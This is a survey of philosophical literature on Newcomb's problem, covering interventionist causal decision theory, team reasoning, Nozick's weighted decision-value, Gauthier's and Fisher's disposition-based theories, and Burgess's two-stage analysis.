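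Two-boxers can reply that these doubts should not count, an argument Stern sets out in *The Chances of Choices* without fully endorsing it. On this view, Newcomb's chooser should be confident that she isn't intervening, but this means only that she probably isn't making a genuine choice. Since rational standards apply only to genuine choices, she should decide as if she were making one. Likewise, a driver who suspects that her steering has locked should still turn the wheel the right way, because if it has locked, nothing she does with the wheel will matter. But unlike a driver whose steering has locked, a predictable chooser still produces her act by deliberating, and if she concludes that she should take one box, she takes one box. Michael Dummett similarly argued against Mackie that believing one's choice is already settled neither helps one decide nor excuses one from deciding.

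### Hitchcock's and Stern's developments

In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, Hitchcock (2015) took from Glymour and Meek the lesson that CDT should be understood in terms of interventions. He extended the approach to cases involving crystal balls and time travellers. These cases are difficult because the agent knows something about the result of her choice before she makes it.

An example in Stern's *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* shows how this causes trouble. An oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking can cause this, and so can a more dangerous genetic condition. Given that she smokes, the condition is less likely, because smoking would account for the low weight. The same is true if she intervenes to smoke. So Glymour and Meek's calculation gives her a reason to smoke, even though smoking can't change the baby's genes. Stern proposes that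 she treat the low weight as the result of an outside intervention, which removes the correlation. According to *Decision and foreknowledge*, Hitchcock's and Stern's theories differ from orthodox CDT only in cases of foreknowledge, so these refinements don't affect Newcomb's problem.

A second difficulty arises without an oracle. In Schwarz's version, an agent gives equal probability to two hypotheses. Under the first, she has a 90% chance of intervening to smoke and a 90% chance of getting cancer. Under the second, both chances are 10%. Neither event influences the other, and they are independent under each hypothesis. But if she supposes that she intervenes to smoke, the first hypothesis becomes 90% likely and her probability of cancer rises from 50% to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). She would then avoid smoking because of a correlation that she knows isn't causal.

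Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, avoids this by adapting Lewis's version of CDT. The agent values the intervention separately under each causal hypothesis, then weights the results by how probable she finds each hypothesis before supposing that she acts. Stern later suggested keeping Glymour and Meek's formula and restricting what counts as a genuine choice. One proposed condition is that the agent must be certain of her own chance of choosing each option, which rules out Schwarz's example. A stricter condition is that the options must have equal chances, which would also help with foreknowledge. Equal chances are hard to reconcile with a predictor who succeeds because people lean towards one option. Stern concedes that upbringing and personality often create such leanings, and that anyone who finds these conditions too demanding may have the beginnings of an argument against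 CDT.

### The act or the decision behind it

An intervention, in Glymour and Meek's sense, is a cause of the act, not the act itself. The obvious candidate for that cause is the chooser's decision or intention, and Stern's dissertation evaluates intentions directly. In one of its examples, Moriah wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes yellowish skin and fatigue, and an obsession with Halloween causes children to colour their skin and gets them ostracised at school. Moriah knows that an iron deficiency would not influence her intention to colour her skin, but an obsession might. If she asks what that intention indicates, she can ignore the fatigue and still take the risk of being ostracised into account. Averaging the advice of CDT and EDT would count both the fatigue and the ostracism.

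This theory recommends taking one box when a Newcomb chooser's intention comes from the predisposition that the predictor detected. Stern accepts that it may also recommend against smoking for someone who suspects that a gene for cancer influences her intention. It therefore doesn't give a one-boxer a general reason to smoke in the lesion case.

Schwarz, in *IDT again*, doubts that the decision could itself be an intervention in Newcomb's problem, since the chooser should be confident that the predictor has foreseen whatever she decides. But even if deliberation does set the decision from outside the model, Eells's graph still favours two-boxing. Intervening on the action node cuts the arrow from the decision to the act, and intervening on the decision node cuts the arrow from X to the decision, but neither cuts the arrow from X to the prediction, so the contents of the box stay the same.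 Anyone defending one-boxing by intervening on the decision therefore has to redraw the graph so that the prediction depends on the decision itself, as Spohn later did.

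## 1991: Hurley on collective action and the appeal of one-boxing

Susan Hurley thought that people drawn to one-boxing may be reasoning as if they were not choosing alone, whereas a one-boxer who redraws the causal graph still treats the choice as one person's. In *Newcomb's Problem, Prisoners' Dilemma, and Collective Action* (1991), she observed that evidential advice is much more attractive in some problems than in others, even when the evidence is equally strong. Many people feel drawn to one-box, and to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with someone who thinks as they do. Far fewer want to give up smoking because smoking would be a sign of a lesion. The strength of the evidence therefore can't explain the difference.

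Hurley suggested that the evidential advice is attractive where people can reason cooperatively. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma can together bring about an outcome both would agree on, a causal power that neither has alone. A smoker has nobody to cooperate with. Hurley thought that people may naturally assume they share such a power in Newcomb's problem, but that the assumption is unwarranted. Her account therefore explains why one-boxing is tempting but does not defend it.

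### What two people can do together

Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) includes a version of the prisoners' dilemma with the same sums of money as Newcomb's problem. Two people, here called Ann and Ben, are in separate rooms. Each can take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1,000,000 if the other leaves the $1,000.

| | Ben leaves the $1,000 | Ben takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
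| Ann leaves the $1,000 | $1,000,000 each | Ann $0, Ben $1,001,000 |
| Ann takes the $1,000 | Ann $1,001,000, Ben $0 | $1,000 each |

Ann faces the same payoffs as the chooser in Newcomb's problem, with Ben's act in place of the prediction. Whatever Ben does, she gets $1,000 more by taking the money. Ben can reason the same way, and if both do, each misses out on $1 million. As in Newcomb's problem, under EDT Ann should leave the money if the two choices are even slightly more likely to match than not.

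Lewis concluded that the two puzzles are the same apart from "inessential trappings". According to *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), José Luis Bermúdez objects that a player in a prisoner's dilemma by definition doesn't know what the other will do, so her act can't be evidence about it. But Ann can expect Ben to choose as she does without knowing whether he will take the money. Arif Ahmed argues that, before a player decides, either choice would be a sign that her partner makes the same one, since it would show where their shared way of reasoning leads.

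Hurley's argument requires a partner. Ann controls only the row of the table and Ben only the column, so neither can guarantee that both become millionaires, but together they can bring about any of the four outcomes. Their combined payoff is $2,000,000 if both leave the money, $1,001,000 if only one takes it and $2,000 if both do. If they ask what they should do as a pair, they will compare these totals, and so they should both leave the money. This comparison doesn't depend on the probability that Ben resembles Ann. Their power is causal in the ordinary sense, since their two acts together make them rich.

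Cooperative and evidential reasoning can therefore recommend different choices. A smoker's choice may be strong evidence about her arteries, but she can't form a plan with the lesion. Conversely, Ann may think Ben's choice is statistically unrelated to hers. EDT then recommends taking the $1,000, although leaving it is still her part in the best plan for the pair. She may want assurance that Ben will do his part, but this is different from thinking that her choice is evidence of his.

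Leslie (1991) gave this kind of power to a single person. He imagined someone whose double in the other half of the universe throws a stone whenever he does. Leslie argued that this person can ensure that a bird dies there by throwing a stone here. He called this "quasi-causing" and thought it as good as real causation for getting things done. If Ben were Ann's double, she could quasi-cause him to leave the money by leaving hers. (Functional decision theory later used a dilemma between identical twins as a test case.) A chooser with such a power over a perfect predictor would have a reason to take one box. Hurley's power gives the chooser no such reason, because it belongs to the pair and neither member can exercise it alone.

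A quicker argument for cooperation needs neither kind of power. If Ann and Ben are equally rational, they will do the same thing, so they can cross out the two outcomes in which they differ and choose the better of the two that remain. Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, pointed out that this inference is too hasty. Perhaps they will act alike because each considers all four outcomes and concludes that taking the money is better, in which case they would match with $1,000 each. Knowing that they will match does not justify ignoring the mismatched outcomes in the reasoning that produces the match. Cooperative reasoning avoids this problem because the pair can consider all four outcomes and still prefer the one in which both leave the money.

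### Team reasoning

Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden later developed the most detailed theories of this way of thinking, which they called team reasoning. *Solving social dilemmas by reasoning about expectations* (2021) gives a version by Guilhem Lecouteux, which for Ann and Ben runs roughly as follows:

1. Ann and Ben are the members of a team.
2. Each identifies with the team.
3. The team has to choose one of the four combinations of acts.
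4. It prefers the combination with the highest total payoff, in which both leave the money.
5. Each wants to do what the team prefers, so each leaves the money.

The case for team reasoning is easiest to see in a game called Hi-Lo, where the players have no conflict of interest. Two people each choose High or Low without communicating. If both choose High, they get $10 each. If both choose Low, they get $5 each, and if they differ, they get nothing. High seems obviously right, but a player who reasons individually should choose it only if she thinks the other is more than one-third likely to choose it. The other player is in the same position, so neither can decide without a view about what the other will do. Both choosing Low is also stable, because neither would gain by switching alone. Players who ask what is best for the two of them will both choose High. *Theories of Team Agency* (2007)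 cites puzzles of this kind, in which orthodox theory fails to explain an apparently rational choice, as one motive for team reasoning.

The prisoner's dilemma is harder, because Ann would gain by letting Ben down. Hurley (2003), in *The limits of individualism are not the limits of rationality*, answered that judging acts by their consequences does not require the agent to be an individual. In *Rational Agency, Cooperation and Mind-reading* (2005), she called whatever is acting the "unit of activity". The consequences of its acts depend on a background, which is everything that happens outside it. If Ann is the unit, Ben's choice belongs to the background, so she holds it fixed and the dominance argument works. If the pair is the unit, Ben's choice is part of what the pair is deciding, and holding it fixed makes no more sense than holding one's left hand fixed while deciding how to lift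 a table.

This shows that the dominance argument depends on who is choosing, but not that Ann should choose as a member of the pair. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, defend team reasoning as rational for someone who identifies with the group. Someone who doesn't identify with Ben can accept all this and still take the $1,000. Hurley thought it hard to justify always treating the individual as the unit of choice. That is a fair challenge, but it would be equally hard to justify always treating the pair as the unit.

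Theories of team reasoning also differ over what Ann should do when she isn't sure that Ben is reasoning as she is. Sugden's team reasoner acts only with assurance that the others will do their part, while Bacharach's can allow for some chance that they won't. The difference matters here because, by leaving the money, Ann gives up $1,000 and gives Ben $1,000,000, which makes the pair $999,000 richer even if Ben takes his $1,000. If the team's goal is the largest total, she should leave the money however little she trusts him, even though she may end up with nothing.

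The doctoral dissertation *Rationality and the Paradoxes of Decision Theory* (1996) argues more generally that Hurley's earlier book *Natural Reasons* fails to resolve these paradoxes, as does any theory that takes preferences as given and asks only for the best means of satisfying them. Even if this criticism is correct, Hurley's 1991 explanation could still be right, since it requires only that people find cooperative reasoning attractive.

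### Whether the predictor can be a partner

The predictor does have a causal role, since it fills the box that the chooser takes, and together they make her a millionaire. It acts before she does, but this alone doesn't rule out cooperation. If Ben had made his choice yesterday, Ann could still think of not taking her $1,000 as completing a plan, much as the last runner in a relay completes what others began. She can't influence his choice, but she couldn't influence it if he were choosing at the same moment in the next room either.

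The lack of a common aim is a more serious problem. Suppose the predictor has no interest in the result. Then the only payoff for the pair to consider is the chooser's, and their best joint action is for the predictor to fill the box and for her to take both, which gets her $1,001,000. So even if she did share a power with the predictor, cooperative reasoning would not lead her to take one box. A predictor who wants only to be right doesn't share her aim either, because it is equally content to predict one-boxing or two-boxing correctly.

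In *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, which appeared in the same journal issue as Hurley's article, Sobel (1991) argued that only certain versions of the problem are prisoners' dilemmas. In these versions, both the chooser and the predictor would rather see one-boxing correctly predicted than two-boxing correctly predicted. Sobel thought this might leave room for a kind of cooperative reasoning.

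Suppose a wealthy sponsor values seeing someone leave the $1,000 as much as an extra $2,000,000. Filling the box costs the sponsor $1,000,000. If it fills the box and the chooser takes only that box, the sponsor is $1,000,000 better off by its own standards. If it leaves the box empty and she takes both, it gains nothing. Yet whatever she does, the sponsor would save $1,000,000 by leaving the box empty. Both parties have a reason to agree on one-boxing and a temptation to cheat. If the sponsor fills the box because it expects her to cooperate, she could reasonably regard taking one box as her side of a bargain.

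Nozick's story doesn't give the being any such interest. Hurley's assumption that it has one is unwarranted but natural, probably because the being appears to offer a million dollars to people who leave the thousand, and it has kept its side of the bargain with nearly everyone before.

If Hurley is right, one-boxing should be less attractive when the predictor is plainly not an agent. Suppose a brain scanner with no goals operates a hatch above the opaque box and has the same 99% record. Many one-boxers would presumably still take one box, because their usual argument is about how much money people leave with, which is the same in this case. Hurley's explanation might then account for only part of the appeal of one-boxing.

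*Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2022) offers a different explanation of one-boxing's appeal. Cooperation can be the best policy when the same players repeat a prisoners' dilemma indefinitely. On this view, one-boxing is similarly right in an indefinitely repeated Newcomb problem but wrong in a single game, and someone drawn to one box may be answering the repeated version. This explanation doesn't require the chooser to share a goal with the predictor, but it doesn't easily account for people who know they will play only once and still think one-boxing is right.

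### Nozick's later view

Hurley was a discussant at Princeton in November 1991 when Nozick gave the lectures that he developed into *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). Nozick had changed his mind about Newcomb's problem after thinking about the visible $1,000, which had received little attention. He said that few people would take both boxes if the visible amount were only $1. If it were $900,000, few would be comfortable leaving it, although EDT still recommends leaving it with a 99% predictor. Nozick inferred that nobody fully trusts the argument for either choice.

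He proposed that people should combine them. An act's decision-value is a weighted sum of its value according to CDT and its value according to EDT:

DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × EEU(A)

Here CEU and EEU are the act's causal and evidential expected utilities, and Wc and We are the weights the chooser gives them. Nozick thought both theories capture legitimate reasons, so he meant the weights as more than a hedge against being wrong about which theory is correct.

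Let X be the amount in the transparent box, and let the weights add up to one. CDT puts two-boxing ahead by X, while EDT puts one-boxing ahead by $980,000 − X. Combining these, one-boxing has the higher decision-value when:

We × $980,000 > X

On Nozick's theory, someone who gives EDT and CDT equal weight takes one box as long as the visible sum is below $490,000. When it is the usual $1,000, any weight on EDT above about 0.102% is enough, so even someone who gives EDT 1% of the weight should take one box.

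The same cutoff applies to a causal decision theorist who suspects that her act might influence the contents of the box. At $1 she takes one box if she gives this a probability above about one in a million, and at $900,000 only if she gives it more than about 92%. One would therefore expect the changes of mind that Nozick described from people who accept only CDT but aren't quite sure about the set-up, and also from people who half believe that they and the predictor are acting together. Nozick's cases suggest that people lack complete confidence in something, but not necessarily in their theory of rational choice.

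Hurley and Nozick disagree more clearly about cases with no possible partner. Nozick's formula gives evidence some weight even when a career choice merely indicates a disease, an idea he had previously thought absurd. In the smoking lesion, if 99% of smokers and 1% of abstainers have the lesion, any evidential weight above about 0.00104 makes abstaining the better choice. Almost anyone who takes one box because of this formula would therefore also have to abstain, unless the weights vary between kinds of problem. Nozick allowed them to vary and said he would welcome a theory of how to set them. Hurley's distinction between cases with and without a partner could supply one, although it would give EDT no weight of its own.

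Nozick described Hurley's position as a "divergent view", on which evidential considerations appeal to people only when they coincide with cooperative reasoning. He offered a possible counterexample. Historians have argued that Calvinists worked hard partly because success was a sign that God had chosen them for salvation, though they believed their work could not influence that choice. These believers could not agree on the outcome with God, who had already decided it. If the history is right, purely evidential behaviour has attracted a great many people.

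Hurley has a better case when the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma change. In one of Nozick's examples, two players get 1,000 units each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. A lone defector gets 1,001 and the cooperator gets nothing. In another, mutual cooperation brings 3 each, only slightly more than mutual defection, but a lone defector gets 500 and the cooperator loses 200. Nozick expected people to cooperate in the first game and defect in the second, and explained the switch by the weights they give to the two theories. Hurley can explain it without giving any weight to EDT. The players gain almost 1,000 each by using their joint power in the first game but hardly anything in the second, where trusting the wrong person also risks a large loss.

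Hurley would need to define the team's goal carefully, however. In the second game, two cooperators get 6 units between them, while a defector and a cooperator get 300. A team that wanted only the highest total would tell one member to exploit the other. Hurley described the players' collective power as a power over agreed outcomes, which helps to rule out this plan, since hardly anyone would agree to lose 200 units so that a stranger could gain 500.

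Nozick later added a third term to his formula to represent an act's symbolic utility, the value it has because of what it stands for. Someone might cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma because doing so symbolises being a cooperative person, even if it has no effect on the other player and is no evidence of what they will do. A one-boxer could try to give the same reason for leaving the $1,000, but she would have to explain whom she was cooperating with.

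## 1985 to 2002: from Gauthier to Fisher's disposition-based decision theory

David Gauthier also wanted to show that cooperation can be rational, but he did not turn the players into a team. In work published in 1985 and 1986, he kept the individual who wants the best outcome for herself and asked her to pursue it through her dispositions, her standing tendencies to act in certain ways. His principle has two parts:

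1. A disposition is rational if, as far as a person can tell, having it serves her at least as well as any other would.
2. An act is rational if it expresses a rational disposition.

The second part matters only when a good disposition leads to an act that leaves the agent worse off. Gauthier's main example was keeping agreements. A "straightforward maximiser" breaks an agreement whenever she would gain by it. A "constrained maximiser" keeps agreements that benefit both sides, if the other person has the same disposition. The philosopher Derek Parfit points out in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that someone who only seemed trustworthy would do better than either. Gauthier replied that people are too "translucent" to hide their intentions reliably, so others will shut a straightforward maximiser out of beneficial agreements. People therefore do better as constrained maximisers,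 and Gauthier concluded that it is rational to keep an agreement even when breaking it would bring more.

The chooser in Newcomb's problem is translucent to the predictor, so the principle seems to support one-boxing. But a disposition to take one box is valuable before the prediction and costs $1,000 afterwards, and the principle leaves open when the disposition must be beneficial.

### When the disposition has to pay

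MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, raised this problem for agreements. Suppose that two people agree to help each other and one of them helps first. The other's trustworthy disposition has already secured that help, so she would now gain by dropping that disposition and becoming a straightforward maximiser. If she does, breaking the agreement expresses the disposition that is now best for her to have, and Gauthier's principle recommends the act he wanted to rule out. He could answer that the disposition is permanent, and that nobody would trust her otherwise. MacIntosh replied that this only shows why she would want to bind herself beforehand, and that she would then have rationally arranged to behave irrationally later.

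Parfit illustrates the same difficulty with a story about two people on a desert island. One regularly threatens to explode a bomb, hoping to enslave the other. The second man turns himself into someone who visibly ignores all threats, which is his only way to stay free. Then the first man has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit distinguishes three versions of Gauthier's principle, which have different implications for this case and for promises.

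| When the disposition must pay | Ignore the fatal threat? | Keep a promise one could safely break? |
|---|---|---|
| When the person acquired it, as far as he could then tell | Yes | Yes |
| Over his life as a whole, as far as he can tell now | Yes, if it once saved his life | Yes, if trustworthiness has paid overall |
| At the time of the act | No | No |

Gauthier at first held the earliest version and said he was "unmoved" by the coconut example. He later adopted the second. Parfit thinks only the third gives a sensible answer on the island, but it fails to support promises, because trustworthiness helps people when they make agreements, not when they keep them.

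The philosopher Justin Fisher adopted Gauthier's idea in *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*. In his abstract, he mentions important problems in Gauthier's formulation without listing them, but his own rule specifies the time that Gauthier's leaves out.

### Fisher's rule

Fisher never published the manuscript in a journal, and its date is uncertain. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, gives none. Fisher (2022), in *Curriculum Vitae*, records a talk on the theory at a workshop for graduate students in Tucson in June 2002, and three more in 2004 and 2005. The theory therefore existed by 2002, although the text may be later. The wording below comes from its abstract and from passages that readers quoted online in 2009. The rule has three steps:

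1. Find the critical point, the latest time before the choice that would have been "a natural opportunity for the normal shaping of dispositions".
2. For each disposition the chooser might have had from then on, work out what having it would cause and how good she could expect the results to be.
3. The rational act is the one that the best of these dispositions yields.

Under Fisher's rule, the chooser need not have acquired the best disposition or even thought about it. One-boxing is rational even for someone who has always been the kind of person who takes both boxes, because the best disposition would have led her to one-box.

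Fisher's critical point also provides an answer to MacIntosh. In short stories such as Newcomb's problem, Fisher placed this point before the first event. People don't normally acquire a new character in the few minutes between receiving help and returning it, so someone who has just received help can't appeal to the disposition that would suit her now. This answer relies on characters changing slowly. If the favour falls due in twenty years, she will have many natural opportunities to change, and Fisher's rule then seems to recommend breaking the promise.

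### Why a causal comparison favours one box

Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time because it reads the chooser's disposition, and that she acts on this disposition when she chooses. If she is disposed to take one box from the critical point on, the predictor will probably detect this and fill that box. The disposition to take one box is therefore worth $990,000, and the disposition to take both is worth $11,000.

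EDT gives the two acts the same values as Fisher's rule does, but Fisher calculates them from what a disposition would cause. CDT intervenes on the act, whereas Fisher's rule in effect intervenes on the predisposition and leaves in place its arrows to both the act and the prediction. Supposing a different disposition changes what is in the box because the disposition comes first and influences the predictor, so the past never depends on the present. If, before the prediction, the chooser were offered a pill that would make her a one-boxer, CDT would recommend taking it, for the same reason and with the same figures. Causal decision theorists disagree with Fisher only when he uses a comparison that applies before the prediction to choose an act that comes after it.

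Applied to the 20,000 people from the discussion of Eells, his argument compares people with the same motives, among whom two-boxers do better by $1,000. If the motives count as dispositions, Fisher instead compares the people with motives for one-boxing to the people with motives for two-boxing. Including slips, the first group averages $990,010 and the second $10,990.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the smoking lesion

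The prisoner's dilemma is less clear-cut. Ann and Ben can each take $1,000 or leave it, and each gets $1,000,000 if the other leaves it. Suppose that Ben can tell with 90% accuracy how Ann is disposed, and that he leaves his money only if he thinks she will leave hers. Her dispositions are then worth:

Leaving the money: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

Taking the money: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

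Under Fisher's rule, she should leave it, as Gauthier would also say. But Fisher discussed a dilemma between two psychologically similar prisoners, and people can be similar without being able to read each other. Suppose Ann and Ben are alike because they had the same upbringing. Giving Ann a different disposition would not change Ben's, so she should take the money. The rule favors cooperation in this case only if we vary the upbringing they shared, and then we are no longer comparing dispositions that Ann alone might have had. Placing the critical point before the story begins therefore does not settle which comparison to make.

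The smoking lesion case is more straightforward. The lesion causes people to love smoking, but a disposition to smoke does not cause the lesion. Being disposed to smoke is therefore worth $1,000 more than being disposed to abstain, so the chooser should smoke. For the same reason, the son in Nozick's story should follow the career he prefers, since no disposition of his could change which man was his father.

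An agent who follows Fisher's rule takes one box and smokes, the combination that Gibbard and Harper thought nobody could consistently choose. Fisher distinguishes the two problems because the disposition is the common cause in Newcomb's problem but another effect of the lesion in the smoking case.

This also limits how far the rule supports one-boxing. Suppose a predictor ignores the chooser's character and only tests her for a gene that makes 99% of its carriers one-boxers. A different disposition would not have given her a different gene, so under the rule she should take both boxes. She cannot tell from a record of 99% accuracy whether the predictor relies on her character or on such a gene.

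### What people use the word "rational" for

Fisher did not think that such verdicts could decide between his theory and CDT. His abstract grants that the usual arguments from intuition give no strong reason to prefer either, and proposes another test:

1. People regularly use a notion of rationality to do certain work, and what this work is can be found out empirically.
2. A theory of rationality is better if it supplies a notion that does this work better.
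3. The disposition-based theory does the work better than CDT.
4. So we should adopt the disposition-based theory.

The test resembles a general method that Fisher called pragmatic conceptual analysis. According to an abstract of his on PhilArchive, the method is to identify the benefits a shared concept has regularly delivered, then give the concept the conditions of application that would best allow it to keep delivering them.

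One likely purpose of judging choices is education in a broad sense. Parents, teachers and friends call choices sensible or foolish, and their comments come too late to change the choice but may change how someone chooses next time. A community that praised two-boxing would raise people who take both boxes and find the opaque one empty. The definition of the critical point fits this reading well, since it refers to the normal shaping of dispositions.

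Gauthier had also appealed to usefulness, and Parfit's criticisms show what Fisher needed to avoid. Gauthier's original argument started from the ordinary view that an act is rational if it is best for the person who performs it. Since people would do better by believing Gauthier's principle instead, it is rational, on the ordinary view, for them to change their minds. Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with the objection that this can't establish the principle. The two conflict, so if the ordinary view is true, Gauthier's principle is false, and if the ordinary view is false, what it implies doesn't matter. Parfit adds that a useful belief need not be true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that a rational person must be named Bertie and wear a pink bow tie, they would still be wrong.

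Fisher's argument is less exposed to both objections. He does not need to start from a theory that he later rejects, and on his method a demon's new reward wouldn't change a concept whose benefits have a long history. His third step is weak, however. People also use the notion of rationality to ask for advice when they already face a choice, such as whether to take one box or two, and CDT seems better suited to this. Since Fisher treats the question as empirical, he needs evidence that shaping character is the more important use. A two-boxer could even accept his account of the word "rational" and still prefer the extra $1,000 to being rational in that sense.

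### Useful dispositions and foolish acts

Parfit's central objection to Gauthier is that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. He adapts a case from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber tells a father to unlock his safe or see his children killed. The father takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but while it lasts he beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts do no good, since the robber saw him take the drug and needs no further proof. Gauthier's principle implies that they are rational because they come from an advantageous disposition, and Parfit finds this very hard to believe.

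Fisher's rule can probably avoid this result. A drug is hardly part of the normal shaping of dispositions, and since the robber was already convinced, a father disposed to spare his manuscripts would have done better than one disposed to burn them. The burning is a side effect of something useful but does not help make it useful.

Chappell, in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, gives a version of the island story that is harder to answer. Tom always carries out his threats, and everyone can tell that he will. He straps on a bomb and makes his neighbour Joe shine his shoes. Joe then takes a pill that makes him visibly disposed to ignore threats whatever the cost, and Tom leaves him alone, until one day a mental glitch makes Tom threaten him again. Joe ignores the threat, and both die. Chappell concludes that the disposition was good to have but that Joe's last act was disastrously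 foolish.

Chappell was partly answering Yudkowsky, who had written that Rachel, a two-boxer, envies Irene, a one-boxer, only for her choice. Chappell thinks Rachel envies Irene's disposition. Rachel would like the predictor to expect her to take one box, so that she could then take both.

Some readers who replied to Chappell distinguished rewards for what people would do from rewards for how they think. Another of Chappell's examples, a demon that tortures anyone who reasons too well, responds to how people think, and no theory of choice can be expected to do well against it. But Tom responds to what Joe would do, just as Newcomb's predictor responds to what the chooser would do, so the distinction does not rule out the shoe-shining case.

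A better reply is that one cannot have the useful disposition without the act. Suppose that a free life is worth 100, a life of shining Tom's shoes 50 and death 0, and that Tom has a one in 1,000 chance of slipping. Ignoring every threat is then worth 99.9. Joe might prefer to ignore threats except when Tom means them, but Tom always means them and would see and exploit the exception, so this disposition is worth about 50. Likewise, someone disposed to take one box unless the million is already there is a two-boxer, and an accurate predictor will leave her box empty. Anyone who calls the final act irrational seems to be recommending the worse disposition.

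Parfit would deny that he is giving this advice. The ordinary theory also recommends that Joe become a threat-ignorer, and differs from Gauthier's only over whether to call the act that follows rational. By the time Tom slips, Joe has already had the benefits of the disposition, and shining the shoes would not take them away. If Joe can't bring himself to shine them, his disposition explains what he does and may excuse it, but Parfit does not accept that it makes the act rational.

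*On Functional Decision Theory*, by Schwarz, makes a similar point about a man who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. He probably wouldn't have been threatened if he had been the sort of person who refuses, but he has been, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option. Schwarz grants that an engineer might want to build agents that refuse. The engineer could give them enough pride to prefer bringing the blackmailer down, and CDT would then recommend refusing.

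MacIntosh had proposed something like this on Gauthier's behalf. If a constrained maximiser has acquired a strong preference for cooperating with people like herself, keeping an agreement is rational in the ordinary sense because it is what she most wants to do. A chooser who would give up more than $1,000 to avoid taking both boxes could likewise take one box under CDT, and a good predictor would reward her. This defends her act without a new theory of rational choice, but it doesn't justify one-boxing for a chooser who cares only about money.

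The reply on Fisher's behalf therefore explains why his verdicts are consistent, but it doesn't show that Joe ought to die for the sake of a disposition that can no longer help him. The same problem arises in a variant of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. If the predictor puts in the million only for people who would leave the $1,000 on seeing it, the disposition to leave it is still worth $990,000 from the critical point, so under Fisher's rule the chooser should leave money that she can see. Christopher Meacham later addressed the separate question of whether what she has since learned should count, by appealing to an agent's initial beliefs.

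### Predictions that come before the chooser

In 2009, readers of the online forum LessWrong discussed Fisher's theory in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. The post outlined a forerunner of functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as though she controlled the output of an abstract computation. Gary Drescher objected that Fisher's theory gives the wrong answer if the predictor examined the state of the universe before the agent was born. The critical point in childhood, when she acquires her disposition, then comes after the box has been filled or left empty, so the theory recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does, although one-boxers can still expect to end up richer. Yudkowsky agreed, and imagined a predictor who had examined the universe a billion years ago. He also asked why Fisher stopped at dispositions to act, when one could just as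 well evaluate dispositions to choose dispositions. Fisher's theory seemed to him close to precommitment, because it settles the later choice from one particular earlier viewpoint.

A defender of Fisher answered that the critics had misplaced the critical point. Fisher had written that in Newcomb's problem it must come before anything determines what is in the opaque box, so if the prediction is a billion years old, the critical point should be older still. The defender added that the matter that eventually gave rise to the agent could count as having dispositions, which led to hers. The critics replied that Fisher had given only informal hints about where to put the critical point, and they questioned whether it could fall before the agent existed.

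The definition does not appear to allow this. It picks out the latest natural opportunity for shaping dispositions, which falls within the agent's own lifetime if she grew up after the prediction. In the usual short version of the story, the latest opportunity also comes before the prediction, so Fisher could require that it be both the latest and before the prediction. When a whole childhood separates the prediction from the choice, no time meets both conditions, and the defender has to drop the requirement that the opportunity be the latest.

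The same trouble arises even if the prediction was made after her birth. Suppose the predictor examined the chooser when she was ten, correctly foresaw how she would turn out, and filled the box or left it empty. She is now thirty, and her character has had twenty years to develop. By Fisher's definition she should take both boxes, while a friend whom an equally accurate predictor examined this morning should take one.

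Moving the critical point back would give both of them the same advice, but it would create a problem in the smoking case. If the early state of the universe can vary in the comparison, we have to consider what the world would have been like if that state had produced someone who abstains. Since the lesion is what makes people love smoking, such a person would probably not have had it. The early state that leads to abstaining would then rank higher, and Fisher's rule would require her to give up smoking to protect her arteries, even though her disposition does not affect them.

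## 2004 to 2010: Burgess and Meacham on commitments made before the prediction

Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, divided the problem into two stages and gave different advice for each, whereas Fisher used the time before the prediction to determine what to do after it. The first stage lasts until the predictor has gathered the information it will use, and the second is everything after that. Burgess argued that in the first stage the chooser should commit herself to taking one box, but that in the second she should take both.

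### CDT's advice in each stage

CDT gives the same two answers. It recommends committing to one box in the first stage, just as it recommends taking a one-boxing pill before the prediction. With the usual 99% accurate predictor, the commitment is worth $979,000 to a chooser who would otherwise take both boxes. After the prediction, a commitment can affect only which boxes she takes, and it costs her $1,000. So if the predictor studies her on Tuesday, she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 on Monday to commit to one box, and up to $1,000 on Wednesday to get out of the commitment.

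Burgess accepted this reversal because the agent's opportunities have changed. On Monday she can influence whether the million goes into the box, and by Wednesday she can't. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) raises the charge of dynamic inconsistency, meaning that a person's earlier and later preferences conflict although her goals have stayed the same. But on Monday the causal decision theorist wants the commitment only for its effect on the predictor. She would rather fool the predictor and take both boxes on Wednesday, so she hasn't changed her mind about the act.

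Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compared this to the toxin puzzle, in which a person wins a large prize if she intends at midnight to drink a mildly harmful toxin the following day. The prize depends only on the intention, so she has no reason to drink the next day. Burgess concluded that someone can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to perform it. But anyone who accepts this may find it hard to form the intention to take one box. On Monday, she and a competent predictor already know that she will have good reason to take both boxes on Wednesday.

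Burgess also argued against one-boxing in the second stage. The figure of $990,000 for taking one box, he said, relies on evidence that the chooser would have only if she took one box. That evidence is hypothetical while she is deliberating, and on the evidence she actually has, taking both boxes always has the better expected outcome. An evidential decision theorist will not accept this description, because the chooser can work out the 99% from the predictor's record before she chooses. Burgess's two kinds of expectation match those EDT and CDT already use, so his distinction is unlikely to persuade anyone who prefers EDT's.

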